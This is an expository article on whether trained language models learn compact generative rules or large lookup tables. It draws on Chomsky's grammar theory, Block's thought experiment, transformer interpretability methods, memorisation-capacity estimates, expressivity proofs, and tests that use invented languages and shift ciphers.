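# Whether trained language models implement compact generative rules or large pattern lookups

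## What would make a model's knowledge a rule or a table

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given everything before it. Developers train it by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. The trained model can handle sentences, sums and programs that don't appear in that text, and researchers disagree about how it does this. The weights may encode compact rules, which are procedures whose description stays short however many inputs they cover. They may instead amount to a lookup table, which stores separate patterns with their outputs and has to grow with the number of cases. Several intermediate arrangements are possible, and one model may contain more than one of them. The difference matters for predicting a model's behaviour, because a rule still applies to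 longer or stranger inputs, while a table fails on inputs that match none of its entries.

### Finite means, unbounded sentences

Linguists faced the same puzzle about people. A speaker has heard finitely many sentences and has a finite brain, yet can understand new sentences without any evident limit. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky described this using Wilhelm von Humboldt's phrase that a language "makes infinite use of finite means". He explained it by proposing that every speaker has mastered a generative grammar, a system of rules that explicitly assigns a structure to each sentence. Such rules can cover more sentences than any finite list because they can apply to their own output. For example, "This is the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese" can take another relative clause, and then another.

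Nobody utters sentences with a million clauses. Chomsky therefore separated competence, the speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in concrete situations. Memory limits, distraction and slips interfere with performance. One of his examples has the subject "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". Most readers stumble over it, but he counts the sentence as grammatical, though hard to accept, because the same rules permit easier relative clauses.

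The distinction between a rule and a table is hard to draw in a network, because a model that fails on deep nesting may have learned the rule but lack the working memory to apply it. Anyone who argues this needs to specify the memory limit, since otherwise no failure could count as evidence against the rule.

Chomsky also warned that a grammar is not a model of a speaker. A grammar specifies the structure of each sentence but not the steps by which anyone arrives at it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) applies a related division, taken from the neuroscientist David Marr, to neural networks. Marr's level of computational theory describes what output should go with each input. His level of representations and algorithms describes how the system gets from input to output, and his level of implementation describes the physical or software medium. Two networks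 can agree at the level of computational theory, giving the same output for every sentence, and still use different algorithms, which are the subject of the dispute over rules and tables.

### What a rule costs and what a list costs

A toy language makes the contrast exact. Chomsky, in *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), considered the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, in which some number of a's precedes the same number of b's. The usual shorthand is aⁿbⁿ. Two rewriting rules generate all of them and nothing else:

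S → aSb  
S → ab

Applying the upper rule twice, starting from S, gives aSb and then aaSbb, and applying the lower rule then gives aaabbb. The two rules form a context-free grammar, which is a finite set of rules that each replace one symbol with a string of symbols. English has the same kind of nested dependencies. "If … then" can enclose "either … or", which can enclose another "if", and every opening word needs its partner.

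The nth string has 2n letters, so a list of the first 1,000 strings contains 2 + 4 + … + 2,000 = 1,001,000 letters, or about a million bits at one bit per letter. The grammar, in the compressed form S → aSb | ab, has eight symbols, which take 24 bits at three bits each, plus a fixed number of bits to explain how to read a grammar. Adding the next thousand strings lengthens the list by 3,001,000 letters but doesn't change the grammar.

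If real sentences have a maximum length, a finite list could contain them all. Chomsky granted this but thought it changed little, because a grammar without recursion would be prohibitively complex, hardly better than a list of strings. Language models also have a maximum input length, so the relevant question for them is how long a description a finite set of cases requires.

Description length gives a way to measure the distinction between a rule and a table. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) defines it as |H| + |D:H|. |H| is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, here a network, and |D:H| is the number needed to state the data with the network's help. Each symbol in the data takes more bits the less probable the network made it. A bare list has a large |H|, while a vague rule has a small |H| but a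 larger |D:H| because it gives the actual symbols lower probability.

Their experiment on aⁿbⁿ measures the trade-off between a network's size and its fit to the data. They started with a small recurrent network, which reads a string symbol by symbol, that solves the task exactly and takes 139 bits to write down. A search procedure then mutated it under different objectives. When the objective was total description length, the search ended with a network that still took 139 bits, or about 1,668 bits with the training data included. When the objective was fit to the data alone, with a limit on network size, the network grew to 430 bits. It described the training strings in 44 fewer bits than the exact solution but took 291 more bits to write down. Those extra bits encoded accidents of the training sample, and on a test set of all strings up to a length threshold, the network did 13 per cent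 worse than the theoretical optimum and gave some correct symbols a probability of zero.

In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) had earlier obtained networks small enough that the researchers could prove them correct on aⁿbⁿ for inputs of any length. A neural network can therefore represent such a rule in full. Ordinary training may not find one, because it does not penalize |H|. The number of weights does not measure |H| either, because a single weight with enough digits could encode an entire corpus, as Abudy and colleagues point out.

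### Between the table and the algorithm

Suppose a system has seen every string of the form aⁿbⁿ up to n = 20 and must classify three new strings as inside or outside the language. The string a²¹b²¹ is inside, while a²¹b²⁰ and a²²b²⁰ are outside. Five kinds of mechanism give different answers.

| Mechanism | What it holds | a²¹b²¹ | a²¹b²⁰ | a²²b²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim table | The 20 strings | rejects | rejects | rejects |
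| Table of partial patterns | The letter pairs aa, ab and bb; an a at the start, a b at the end | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Analogical generalisation | The 20 strings and a measure of similarity | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Bag of heuristics | "Starts with a", "ends with b", "no a after a b", "even length" | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Algorithm | Count the a's, count the b's, compare | accepts | rejects | rejects |

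Analogical generalisation treats a new item as similar stored items are treated, without an abstract rule. For example, an English speaker might give the invented verb "spling" the past tense "splang" on the model of "sing". Here, analogy favours the ill-formed a²¹b²⁰, which is one letter away from a stored string, over the well-formed a²¹b²¹, which is two letters away. The bag of heuristics consists of partial rules, each true of every string in the language, whose outputs are summed to give an answer. It does better than analogy but still accepts the ill-formed a²²b²⁰.

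Adding more heuristics would handle that string and the next one. For strings up to any fixed length, a large enough set of heuristics classifies strings the same way counting does, and so does a large enough lookup table. The mechanisms differ in how fast their descriptions grow as the number of cases increases.

### Block's conversing table

The philosopher Ned Block took this point to its extreme in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Block imagined programmers who write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's remarks are sensible, and store them all in the machine. The machine finds the conversations that begin with the judge's opening sentence, picks one at random and types its next line. After each reply, it searches again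 for conversations that match the whole exchange so far. It can answer sensibly whatever the judge types, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because programmers thought of every clever remark beforehand. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Block estimated that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. At a hundred sentences an hour, a table of all hour-long conversations would have 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. His argument needs only that the machine be logically possible, but no real network could store such a table. Storage limits alone do not rule out a smaller hybrid that he also sketched. It combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words such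 as "father".

Block considered a Chomskyan objection: without boredom, death and finite memory, people could converse for ever, whereas the machine would still stop at the end of its longest entry. He conceded this, but answered that stating the idealisation already requires distinguishing memory from the mechanisms that process language, and that distinction concerns internal structure. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour instead of its inner process. Neither side disputes that a table and a rule can give the same answers on every test up to a given length. Longer tests can expose the table if the tester knows or guesses where its entries stop.

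Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a deflationary position on which language models approximate Block's machine, relying on counts of word sequences or, at best, shallow heuristics. They themselves hold that a single model contains mechanisms ranging from memorised fragments to compact circuits, so the question has to be asked separately for each task. Abudy and colleagues hold that networks able to express exact rules often settle for approximations because the training objective is wrong. Another view is that models do tasks such as arithmetic with a bag of heuristics. Some researchers hold that linguistic generalisations are not rules at all, in people or in machines.

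### The parts of a transformer

To look for a rule or a table inside a model, one needs a list of parts. Today's assistants run mainly on the transformer, an architecture that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as a series of components reading from and writing to a shared channel. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token then receives a vector, a long row of numbers. That vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Leaving out some rescaling, layer ℓ does this:

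hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where h is the residual stream and h′ is the stream after the attention step. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. One run from input tokens to these probabilities is a forward pass. To write a paragraph, the model adds a token to the text and runs again.

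Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that and earlier positions, turns the matches into weights, uses the weights to sum the values, and adds the result to the stream. When most of the weight falls on one position, researchers say the head attends to it.

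The feed-forward or MLP layers work on each position separately, and they look much more like a table. Without its constant terms, such a layer computes

MLP(x) = Σᵢ φ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Each neuron i compares the incoming vector x with its own pattern kᵢ. A nonlinear function φ turns the match into a strength, and the neuron adds its fixed vector vᵢ, scaled by that strength, to the stream. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, found that the patterns correlate with recognisable kinds of text, shallow ones in lower layers and more semantic ones in higher layers. The vectors vᵢ, especially in the upper layers, give more weight to tokens likely to come right after that text. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Each layer typically has four times as many neurons as its input vector has entries, according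 to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), so a model whose vectors have 768 entries has 3,072 pairs of kᵢ and vᵢ per layer.

The formula alone isn't enough to conclude that two-thirds of the model is a lookup table. Many neurons fire at once, to different degrees, and later layers take the sum of their responses as input. Geva and colleagues themselves describe a layer's output as a composition of its memories, which later layers refine. Units of this form can store separate facts, act as heuristics that each add weight to an answer, or carry out the steps of a calculation, and the formula is the same in all three cases.

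### A compact circuit: the induction head

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for how the network behaves on some task. The best-known example is the induction circuit, which finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied it in 34 transformers.

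Suppose a story introduces Ilse Tarvin, and many sentences later the name "Ilse" comes up again. Take each name to be one token.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head adds to the stream at "Tarvin" the information that the token before it was "Ilse".
2. In a later layer, at the new "Ilse", the induction head's query matches keys that carry "the token before me was Ilse". The match picks out "Tarvin".
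3. The induction head copies the identity of that token forward and raises the logit of "Tarvin".

The circuit needs two layers because "Tarvin" and the second "Ilse" share no information at the start, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. The paper's experiments used a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLP neurons.

Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running the model on a random sequence of tokens that then repeats, where stored statistics about which words follow which don't help. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token the first time and raise that token's logit. They stress that this is a simple algorithm, not a fixed table of word-sequence statistics, because it works whatever the two tokens are. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, while two heads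 at the sizes used in OpenAI's GPT-2 small (vectors of 768 numbers and heads of width 64) have about 393,000 weights in total. The circuit also relies on a table that gives each token its starting vector, but that table grows with the number of tokens, not the number of pairs.

Olsson and colleagues have causal evidence that, in small attention-only models, induction heads produce most of the improvement in prediction as a text goes on. Their evidence for the same claim in large models is correlational. They also propose that the heads in larger models match approximately, completing a pattern from tokens that are only similar to the current ones. If so, the same circuit comes close to analogical generalisation, which is a reason not to expect each mechanism to fit one row of the table above.

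### Intervening on a network

Claims like these rest on experiments that change a value inside the network during a forward pass and record what happens to the output.

Ablation removes a component by replacing its output with zero or with its average output. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) ablated the induction heads that copy single tokens. The models then paraphrased passages they would otherwise have copied word for word. The paraphrases came from a parallel set of heads that copy whole words by meaning, so when an ablation leaves behaviour partly intact, a second mechanism may be producing what remains.

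Activation patching replaces an internal value with the one computed on another input. If a vector from a run on "The capital of Italy is" goes into a run on "The capital of France is" and the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the vector carried the identity of the country. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends this in most situations over ablation, which replaces values with zeros or averages and can push a network into states that no real input produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) also raises this concern. Patching a value from an intact prompt into a corrupted run tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the right answer, while patching in the other direction tests whether the original value is necessary for it.

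Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that a circuit, or a program extracted from the weights, reproduces. If the full model's logit for the right answer is 4.0 higher than for a rival answer, and the circuit's is 3.4 higher, faithfulness is 85 per cent. The figure depends on what the experimenter does with the rest of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices, including which values replace the original activations and at which token positions, and finds that existing evaluations are sensitive to all six. A large lookup table can also be a highly faithful circuit.

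An interchange intervention is a patch that tests a hypothesis about how a model computes its output. For example, the hypothesis might be that a model adds three numbers by first forming a subtotal of the first two. In a run on 5 + 1 + 7, the value thought to hold the subtotal should be 6. Inserting that value into a run on 2 + 3 + 4 should change the output from 9 to 10. A single success proves little, but a hypothesis that correctly predicts the output over thousands of such swaps has captured something about the order of the computation.

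Barez and colleagues note that models sometimes encode a concept as a direction in the space of activations, which many neurons share, so the variable may not sit in one neuron. Distributed alignment search therefore uses gradient descent to search for a rotation of the activation space in which swapping a chosen set of directions, a subspace, has the effects that the hypothesis predicts. In the addition case, it might find that twenty directions out of 768 hold the subtotal, and that swapping those alone turns 9 into 10. Because the search fits the subspace to the hypothesis, its score is good evidence only when measured on pairs of inputs that the search did not use.

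## What counting and computability arguments establish

An exhaustive lookup table for language would be enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible ten-token contexts, and many English sentences are longer than that. Whether such a table could fit in a model depends on how much information the weights can hold, which several groups have measured.

### Bits per parameter

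Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style transformers on sequences of random tokens. Random sequences have no regularities, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. For example, 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 take 64 × 11 = 704 bits to write down. If a trained model's predictions make it possible to encode them in 104 bits, the model has stored 600 bits about them. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Full-precision weights raised this only to 3.83. The team presented the work at ICML in July 2026 as *How much can language models memorize?*, with the same estimate of 3.6.

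At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters holds 2.88 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Specifying one token out of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so the model could store about 1.8 billion arbitrary next tokens. There are 2.5 billion possible pairs of tokens, so a table with an entry for every two-token context would not fit. A table for ten-token contexts would be too big by a factor of about 5 × 10³⁷.

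A table could leave out most of those contexts because they are gibberish, but even the training text alone doesn't fit in the model. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. If each token carries even two bits that the preceding text doesn't predict, the training text contains 30 trillion bits of information, about a thousand times the model's capacity. In their experiments on real text, models memorised until they reached capacity. With still larger datasets, they held less information about the particular texts and began to generalise.

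Other set-ups give lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same procedure with random labels and a different family of small transformers, and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) used random "facts" of the form (Paris, capital of, France) and searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could recall all of them. For sets of 1,560 facts or more, these networks stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. None of these figures is a proven maximum, since better training might store more, but the argument doesn't depend on them. A 16-bit weight can't hold more than 16 bits, so 8 billion weights hold at most 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits, which is far short of 10⁴⁷.

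Basareh and colleagues also found that the width their networks needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, and vectors of 19 numbers were enough for 49,920 facts. However, each network also has a table that gives every entity its own starting vector. That table grew in step with the number of facts and held 99 per cent of the parameters at 49,920 facts, so the result does not show that a large lookup table can fit in a small number of parameters.

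Some of their datasets had structure, such as one in which every relation was symmetric (if A is a sibling of B, then B is a sibling of A). With 360 or more facts, learning these datasets took a narrower network than learning the same number of random facts, so training had found a way to avoid storing each fact separately. This advantage disappeared when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size. The architecture could represent the shorter description in both cases, but training found it only when it was better tuned.

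The counting argument rules out a table with one entry per context, but not a compressed store of partial patterns. A pattern that mentions only the last two tokens applies to 50,000⁸, or about 4 × 10³⁷, of the ten-token contexts. If each pattern takes 100 bits, an 8-billion-parameter model has room for nearly 300 million of them, and several can apply to the same context, with their contributions to the prediction added together. Such a store gives some prediction for every context, including those absent from training. The counting argument therefore doesn't establish whether a model uses a bag of heuristics or a compact rule.

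### The finite-function objection

A sceptic can also use finiteness to argue against rules. Every deployed model has a maximum input length and computes with limited precision, so it computes a finite function, and some finite table would give the same outputs. On this view, no language model literally has unbounded competence, whatever its weights.

The same is true of people. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) cites corpus studies showing that clauses nested in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep. Chomsky's notion of competence leaves such limits aside, and anyone who accepts that idealisation for speakers can't reject it for networks merely because networks are finite.

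This reply removes an objection but doesn't show that any model has a rule. Whether one does still depends on how fast the mechanism's description would have to grow as inputs get longer. For example, there are 512 balanced strings of round brackets nested at most two deep at length 20 and 524,288 at length 40, so a list of them grows about a thousandfold over that doubling. A rule's description also grows, but far more slowly. Yao and colleagues proved that a network whose heads each attend to a single position needs numerical precision that grows at least in proportion to log n to recognise such strings of length n. Their construction needs no more than that, so doubling the length adds roughly one bit to each number.

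Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) compared transformers with finite automata in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. They proved that every fixed-precision transformer has an equivalent automaton, which is a form of the sceptic's finite table. They also proved that the automaton can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. The proof uses transformers that count up to 2^(2ᴺ) but whose size grows only polynomially in N. The count reaches about 4.3 billion at N = 5 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ at N = 6. The network can therefore be a vastly shorter description of the same behaviour than the equivalent table.

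These proofs cover specially built languages and an idealised form of attention, and they do not show whether training ever finds such weights. They also concern families of networks, with a different network for each problem size. A trained model is a single network of fixed size, so researchers cannot observe how its description grows with the problem. They have to work out from its mechanism which parts would need more entries to handle longer inputs.

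### Shortcuts through long computations

A transformer with 50 layers performs 50 layers of operations in sequence, however long the input is. If a task takes a thousand sequential steps, this limited depth might suggest that the model can produce the answer in one forward pass only by looking up a stored answer.

That doesn't follow, as Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. They asked how transformers could track the state of a finite automaton, which changes with each input symbol:

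qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Here qₜ is the state after t symbols, σₜ is the latest symbol and δ is the transition table. For example, a lamp might have three inputs: "press" flips it, "off" turns it off and "wait" leaves it alone. A transformer could find the lamp's state after 1,000 inputs by following them in order, using one layer per input.

A faster method is to combine the inputs before knowing the starting state, which is possible because each input is a function from old states to new ones. "Press" followed by "press" has the same effect as "wait". "Off" followed by "press" leaves the lamp on, whatever its state was before. One round of computation combines neighbouring inputs into pairs, the next combines pairs into fours, and ten rounds cover 1,024 inputs. A lamp with two states has only four such functions, so every round can use the same table of 16 combinations.

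Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can simulate every finite automaton this way. For inputs of length T, the depth grows with log T, and the width depends on the number of states, not on T. For a large class of automata, which they call solvable, the depth doesn't need to grow with T. The proof relies on the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which breaks an automaton down into wrap-around counters and resettable memory units, roughly as a whole number breaks down into primes. The remaining automata contain certain complicated groups of permutations, the smallest of which has 60 elements. If a standard conjecture about circuits is true, no transformer with a fixed depth and reasonable width can simulate these automata on long inputs.

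One of these shallow solutions combines a compact rule with a lookup table to compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A single layer can do this by using attention to add up the 1s from all positions at once, which is the compact rule, and the MLP to look up whether the total is odd or even. With ordinary neurons, the MLP has to store the answer for each total separately, so the table grows in proportion to the length of the input. Strings of length 100 require 101 entries, while a table of whole strings would need 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

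Proofs about how network size grows with input length can also rule out less at realistic lengths than they seem to. A cruder solution splits an input of length T into √T blocks and looks up each one. Its width grows exponentially with √T, so Liu and colleagues set it aside as uninteresting. For a sequence of 100 binary inputs, however, it needs only ten layers with about a thousand block patterns each, which a modest network could hold.

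These results concern what a transformer can represent. To see what training finds, the team trained GPT-2-like models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of length 100. The models saw at most a million sequences, too small a fraction of the possible ones for them to have succeeded by memorising whole inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99 per cent of states right on new sequences of the same kind. More complicated automata needed deeper networks, as the theory predicts. Training was unstable, and some runs lost accuracy as they went on. The researchers found some attention patterns that match their constructions, but they don't claim that the trained networks implement those constructions in full.

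The same models did badly on other kinds of input. In the parity task, each training symbol was a 1 with probability one half, so nearly every training string contained between 35 and 65 of them. When the researchers changed that probability, accuracy fell and the errors came on strings with unusual numbers of 1s, as one would expect if the networks count the 1s and then look up the answer in a table with missing entries. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than the training sequences. Randomly shifting the position labels during training helped but didn't remove the problem. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, made no such errors.

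A shallow network can compute an answer it has never stored and still fail outside its training range. Poor length generalisation is therefore good evidence that part of the mechanism depends on which cases training covered, but weak evidence that the whole mechanism is a lookup table. One conjecture, supported by separate evidence, is that models tend to succeed on longer inputs when a short program of a suitable kind solves the task.

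### Parsing nested structure

Language needs more than a fixed list of states, because a grammar can put phrases inside phrases. Yao and colleagues built a transformer with D + 1 layers that recognises strings of several types of bracket, such as "( [ ] )", nested no deeper than a limit D. Each layer matches and cancels the innermost brackets that are still unmatched, which exposes the next level.

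Two layers are enough to generate the strings. Suppose the text so far is "( [ ]". The first layer computes the depth at each position by subtracting the number of closing brackets from the number of opening ones, which gives 1 at the end. The second layer uses the depths to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket, here "(", so ")" may come next. Neither network stores any strings. The trained networks also generalised to much longer inputs with near-perfect accuracy, but only if each position's label was its place divided by the length of the string. With the two standard ways of labelling positions, they did not generalise well beyond the training lengths, although the rule they needed to represent was the same.

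*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond brackets to context-free grammars whose derivation trees all have a fixed depth. In its construction, each transformer block handles one level of the tree. Attention gathers the symbols that belong to one phrase, and the MLP neurons look the group up in a stored list of the grammar's rules and output the phrase's type. The number of layers grows in proportion to the grammar's depth, while the number of states in an equivalent finite automaton can grow exponentially with depth. With 30 phrase types and a depth of 6, that could be 30⁶, or 729 million, states.

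This construction contains a lookup table of grammar rules rather than sentences. The number of neurons grows with the number of different tree shapes, and Nandakumar and colleagues concede that their bound is loose for real collections of English sentences.

Parsing English exactly takes a very large transformer, at least in the construction given by *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023). The paper shows how a transformer can run the inside-outside algorithm, which computes the probability that each stretch of a sentence forms a phrase of each type. With a grammar taken from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed English, the construction needs 50 layers, 1,600 attention heads per layer and vectors with 80,000 entries to parse a 25-word sentence. BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, has 12 layers, 12 heads per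 layer and vectors with 768 entries.

An approximation needs a much smaller network. Zhao and colleagues kept only the 20 most frequent phrase types and compressed the calculation further, which reduced the requirement to 15 attention heads per layer. On a measure of agreement with the correct phrases, this version scored 71 per cent, compared with 79 for the exact algorithm and under 40 for a simple baseline. They also proved that the exact algorithm predicts missing words as well as possible on text generated by such a grammar. A network that comes closer to it will therefore make better predictions. This is a reason to expect that trained models do some approximate parsing, but it doesn't show that they do.

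Unlimited nesting is harder. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* that transformers with a fixed number of layers can't recognise some context-free languages, if the circuit conjecture that limits shortcuts is true. They prove that a transformer can recognise every context-free language if it repeats a block of layers about log N times for an input of N symbols and has about N⁶ blank symbols as working space, which is 64 million for 20 input symbols. Grammars that give each string at most one structure need only about N³ blanks, or 8,000 for the same input, but somewhat more repetition. In their experiments, trained transformers with repeated layers and blanks often did better than fixed-depth ones, by 4 to 8 percentage points on the harder languages.

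### Writing out the steps

Ordinary language models can also repeat their layers by writing out their working before answering, because each added token brings another forward pass. A 50-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens runs up to 50,000 layers in sequence, reusing the same weights for each token. The text stores the intermediate results, so the weights need to contain only a single step of the computation.

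Parity becomes easy when the model writes, after each symbol, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the current symbol, which makes four cases. The model never uses the total number of 1s, so an unusual total can't cause an error. The same method works for the automata that no fixed-depth transformer can simulate in one pass, because each written token needs just one transition.

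Liu and colleagues tested this by training transformers to write out the intermediate states and biasing their attention towards recent positions. These models kept perfect accuracy on longer strings and on strings with unusual proportions of 1s, where the single-pass models had failed. Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee this accuracy on its own, because the model still has to find the right symbol at each step. The result also comes from small models whose training was designed to produce a loop.

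Writing intermediate steps lets a transformer do more computation but doesn't increase how much information its parameters can store. According to *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025), some finite languages require a number of parameters roughly proportional to the number of their strings, whether or not the transformer writes intermediate steps. If the strings follow no pattern, the model can't produce them by repeating a short step, so it has to store the information.

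The answer may therefore depend on how the same model is used. If asked for the product of two large numbers at once, it might combine many partial patterns and get only some of the digits right. If it can write out intermediate steps, it might carry out long multiplication one digit at a time. The model and its text would then carry out the algorithm together, much as a person does with pencil and paper. Each step would still come from a single forward pass, which could itself be a small lookup.

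Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance also applies to long written solutions. A model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time will complete a 1,000-step calculation without error only about 37 per cent of the time. A model that scores low on long problems may therefore have the correct rule and occasionally slip in applying it. To distinguish this from a missing rule, an experimenter has to check where the errors occur in the working.

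## What outputs alone can show

Counting arguments rule out a table with an entry for every context, but a model could still store hundreds of millions of partial patterns and add up their contributions. Many researchers have tried to narrow the remaining possibilities by studying only what models write. These tests don't require access to the weights, so outsiders can run them on commercial models. But it is hard to find inputs for which a rule and a store of patterns would give different answers.

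### Languages invented for the test

If a rule appears nowhere in the training text, a model can't have stored examples of it. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages in plain English and asked models to write in them without examples. They were testing the view that a model's output reflects only which symbols tend to occur near which others. They used GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction training, and Qwen with and without written reasoning, and collected 50 outputs from each for every task.

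One group of prompts used pairs of letters that are rare in English. When GPT-4o was given an ordinary request for a story, the median share of rare pairs in its output was zero. When the prompt listed the pairs but still asked for an English story, the share was 0.2 per cent. When the prompt presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, the share rose to 57 per cent. The presence of the pairs in the prompt therefore can't explain the output by itself. OLMo and Qwen behaved similarly, but Llama hardly used the pairs.

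In another group, models had to add an irrelevant verb to each verb and mark it with the ending -qw. When prompts also specified that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning to the original, the paired verbs were less similar in every model.

The hardest task was translating between two invented systems, which meant satisfying 15 or more constraints at once. In one version, -qw marks the past tense in the first system and the future in the second, so copying the ending gives the wrong tense. In the other, the correct answer is mostly digits and punctuation and shares no characters with the prompt. On this second version, Qwen with written reasoning had a median overlap with the correct answer of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0. Qwen with reasoning sometimes gave the exact answer.

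To check for memorisation, the team searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings typical of their prompts and answers. They found only one of the strings, at most four times per corpus and in unrelated contexts. They also used the corpora as lookup tables to continue 12 versions of the translation prompts. In one case, a table's top prediction was a token from the correct answer, but in the wrong place. The corpora include OLMo's training text, but OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's, so the search provides only indirect evidence about that model.

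Stored answers can't produce these results, but something other than a compact rule for each language could. The prompt contained the rule, so the weights only had to supply a way of applying it. If the instruction switched on a copying mechanism like the induction circuit, that could account for the stories in rare letter pairs. Copying can't account for the answers in digits and punctuation, but the only model that did well on those wrote out its reasoning first, so it could handle the constraints one at a time.

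Familiarity also affected scores. Every model scored lower on writing a story in the new language than on adding unrelated verbs, even though the story involved one main constraint and the verbs involved two or three. The best predictor of a low score was that the correct answer contained no ordinary English. Zimmerman and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because they scored the tasks on different scales.

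### Common and rare ciphers

Some rules occur in training text in several versions, some much more often than others. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so with a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". Anyone who can decode a shift of 3 by counting back through the alphabet can also decode a shift of 2. A system that learned each shift separately from examples would do well only on the common ones, which are 1, 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 13 (which internet forums use to hide spoilers).

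For *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on all 25 shifts, with 100 ordinary sentences each. It decoded 82 per cent of them correctly at a shift of 1, 76 per cent at 3 and at least half at 13, but fewer than 3 per cent at every other shift. The match with frequency isn't perfect, since 13 is by far the most common shift in the web text they examined but not the one GPT-4 decoded best. They found similar contrasts in other tasks that have a common version and an equally simple rare one:

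| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Shift of 1 | 82% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Forming an acronym | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Applying a function | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Writing Pig Latin | Ending -ay | 39% | Ending -uv | 13% |

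The common function converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Sorting numbers is a useful control because ascending and descending order appear about equally often in web text. GPT-4 scored 82 per cent on one order and 80 per cent on the other.

The probability of the answer also made a difference. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

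Only one output fits an encoded message, so how common that output is as text shouldn't matter. But if the model can only roughly estimate how well each output fits, it can't rule out several of them and will tend to choose the one most common as text. Given a message encoded with a shift of 8, GPT-4 answered "Say what you, think and then be silent" when the correct decoding was "But this time, there may also be another reason".

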